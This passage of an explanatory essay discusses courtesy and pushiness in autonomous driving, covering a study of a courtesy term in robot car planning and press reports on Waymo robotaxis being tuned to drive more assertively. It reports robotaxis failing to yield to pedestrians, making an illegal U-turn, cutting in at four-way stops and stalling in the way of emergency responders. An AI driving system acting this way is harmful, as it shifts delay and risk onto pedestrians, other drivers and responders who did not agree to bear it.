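Another simulation had an obstacle in the robot's lane, a driver coming the other way and a third car behind the robot. With a high enough weight on courtesy, the robot backed up to block the third car so that the oncoming driver could get through. Sun and colleagues call this truly collaborative, though perhaps impractical on real roads. But the robot was courteous only to the oncoming driver. If the third car had a person in it, the robot would have moved the burden from one person to another, which is pushy by the definition used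 here.

The researchers also tested whether human drivers behave as if they have a courtesy term. From 153 recorded lane changes on a California highway, they used 100 to learn the drivers' cost functions, once with the term and once without. On the other 53, the version with the term produced paths closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. This fits the idea that people are courteous, but a driver who leaves a larger gap may also be trying not to get hit from behind. The version without the term included only a simple penalty for closeness to other cars, which may not have fully captured that caution.

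No participants drove around the courteous robot, so the paper can't show whether people would find it considerate. Designers also have to choose how much weight the robot gives to courtesy, because recordings of human drivers show only how courteous people are, not how courteous a robot should be. Sun and colleagues suggest a higher weight than human drivers use, particularly when the car has no passengers, which would apply to a robotaxi on its way to a pickup.

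### Robotaxis that drive more assertively

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has deliberately made its cars more assertive. In June 2025, SFist's *Your Waymo May Be Driving More Like a Human* relayed a San Francisco Chronicle report that the cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had almost finished crossing. David Margines, a product director at Waymo, argued that assertive drivers are more predictable because they do what other people on the road expect. He also said the change had made the cars safer, citing company data that SFist had not seen.

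The change was more obvious by December 2025. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), another Waymo product director, Chris Ludwick, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding in busy San Francisco, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

People's reactions depended partly on where they were. A frequent passenger who used to avoid Waymos for trips downtown now takes them there, although they sometimes pass other cars alarmingly closely. A man on a crosswalk was surprised when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it. Police in San Bruno stopped another Waymo for an illegal U-turn, and the operator apologised over the car's speaker. According to Bindley, Waymo says its cars are designed to respect the rules of the road.

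Some of this driving isn't pushy. In an NPR interview published as WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said that Waymos used to let the other driver go whenever two cars reached a four-way stop together. Now a Waymo that arrives first is more likely to go first, which is fair to the other drivers. But Bindley also described a Waymo that set off alongside the car next to it at a four-way stop instead of waiting its turn, which made others wait longer than they should have.

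Margines's argument is about whether people can correctly predict the car, so it applies to manipulation more than to pushiness. A pedestrian may correctly predict that a car will start moving close behind them and still feel hurried. Ludwick's argument does address the burden on people, and resembles the reply that a robot that holds back may burden them more. But assertive driving helps the passenger and the drivers behind, while some of the burden falls on the pedestrian in front. None of these reports measures how much time either group gains or loses, or explains whether Waymo's planner uses predictions of people's reactions to get them to yield.

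Cars that stop can also cause serious problems. SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (June 2026) summarised a CNN investigation into hundreds of incidents. Waymos had allegedly failed to yield to pedestrians and had close calls with cyclists and schoolchildren, but they had also stalled in large numbers during a power outage and obstructed emergency responders. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. A single setting for assertiveness would not fix both kinds of problem, because a car can be too assertive at a crosswalk and too passive in front of an ambulance.

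Waymo's main evidence of safety is its injury record. In December 2025, Bindley reported that Waymo's cars had driven 100 million driverless miles and, by the company's figures, had 91 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. That is a strong reason to want such cars on the road, but it doesn't measure the inconvenience they impose. If a car had made one person wait 2 seconds longer than necessary on each of those miles, people would have lost about 55,600 hours, or more than six years, with no change in the injury rate.

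A company could measure the burden with the tracking data its cars already need for driving. It could count how often other drivers brake hard after a robotaxi moves in front of them, and compare how long pedestrians wait when a robotaxi approaches and when a human driver does. Reports of near misses would capture some of the risk, but not the delay. Arizona lawmakers proposed making companies report near misses to regulators, but according to SFist, the bill failed to advance.
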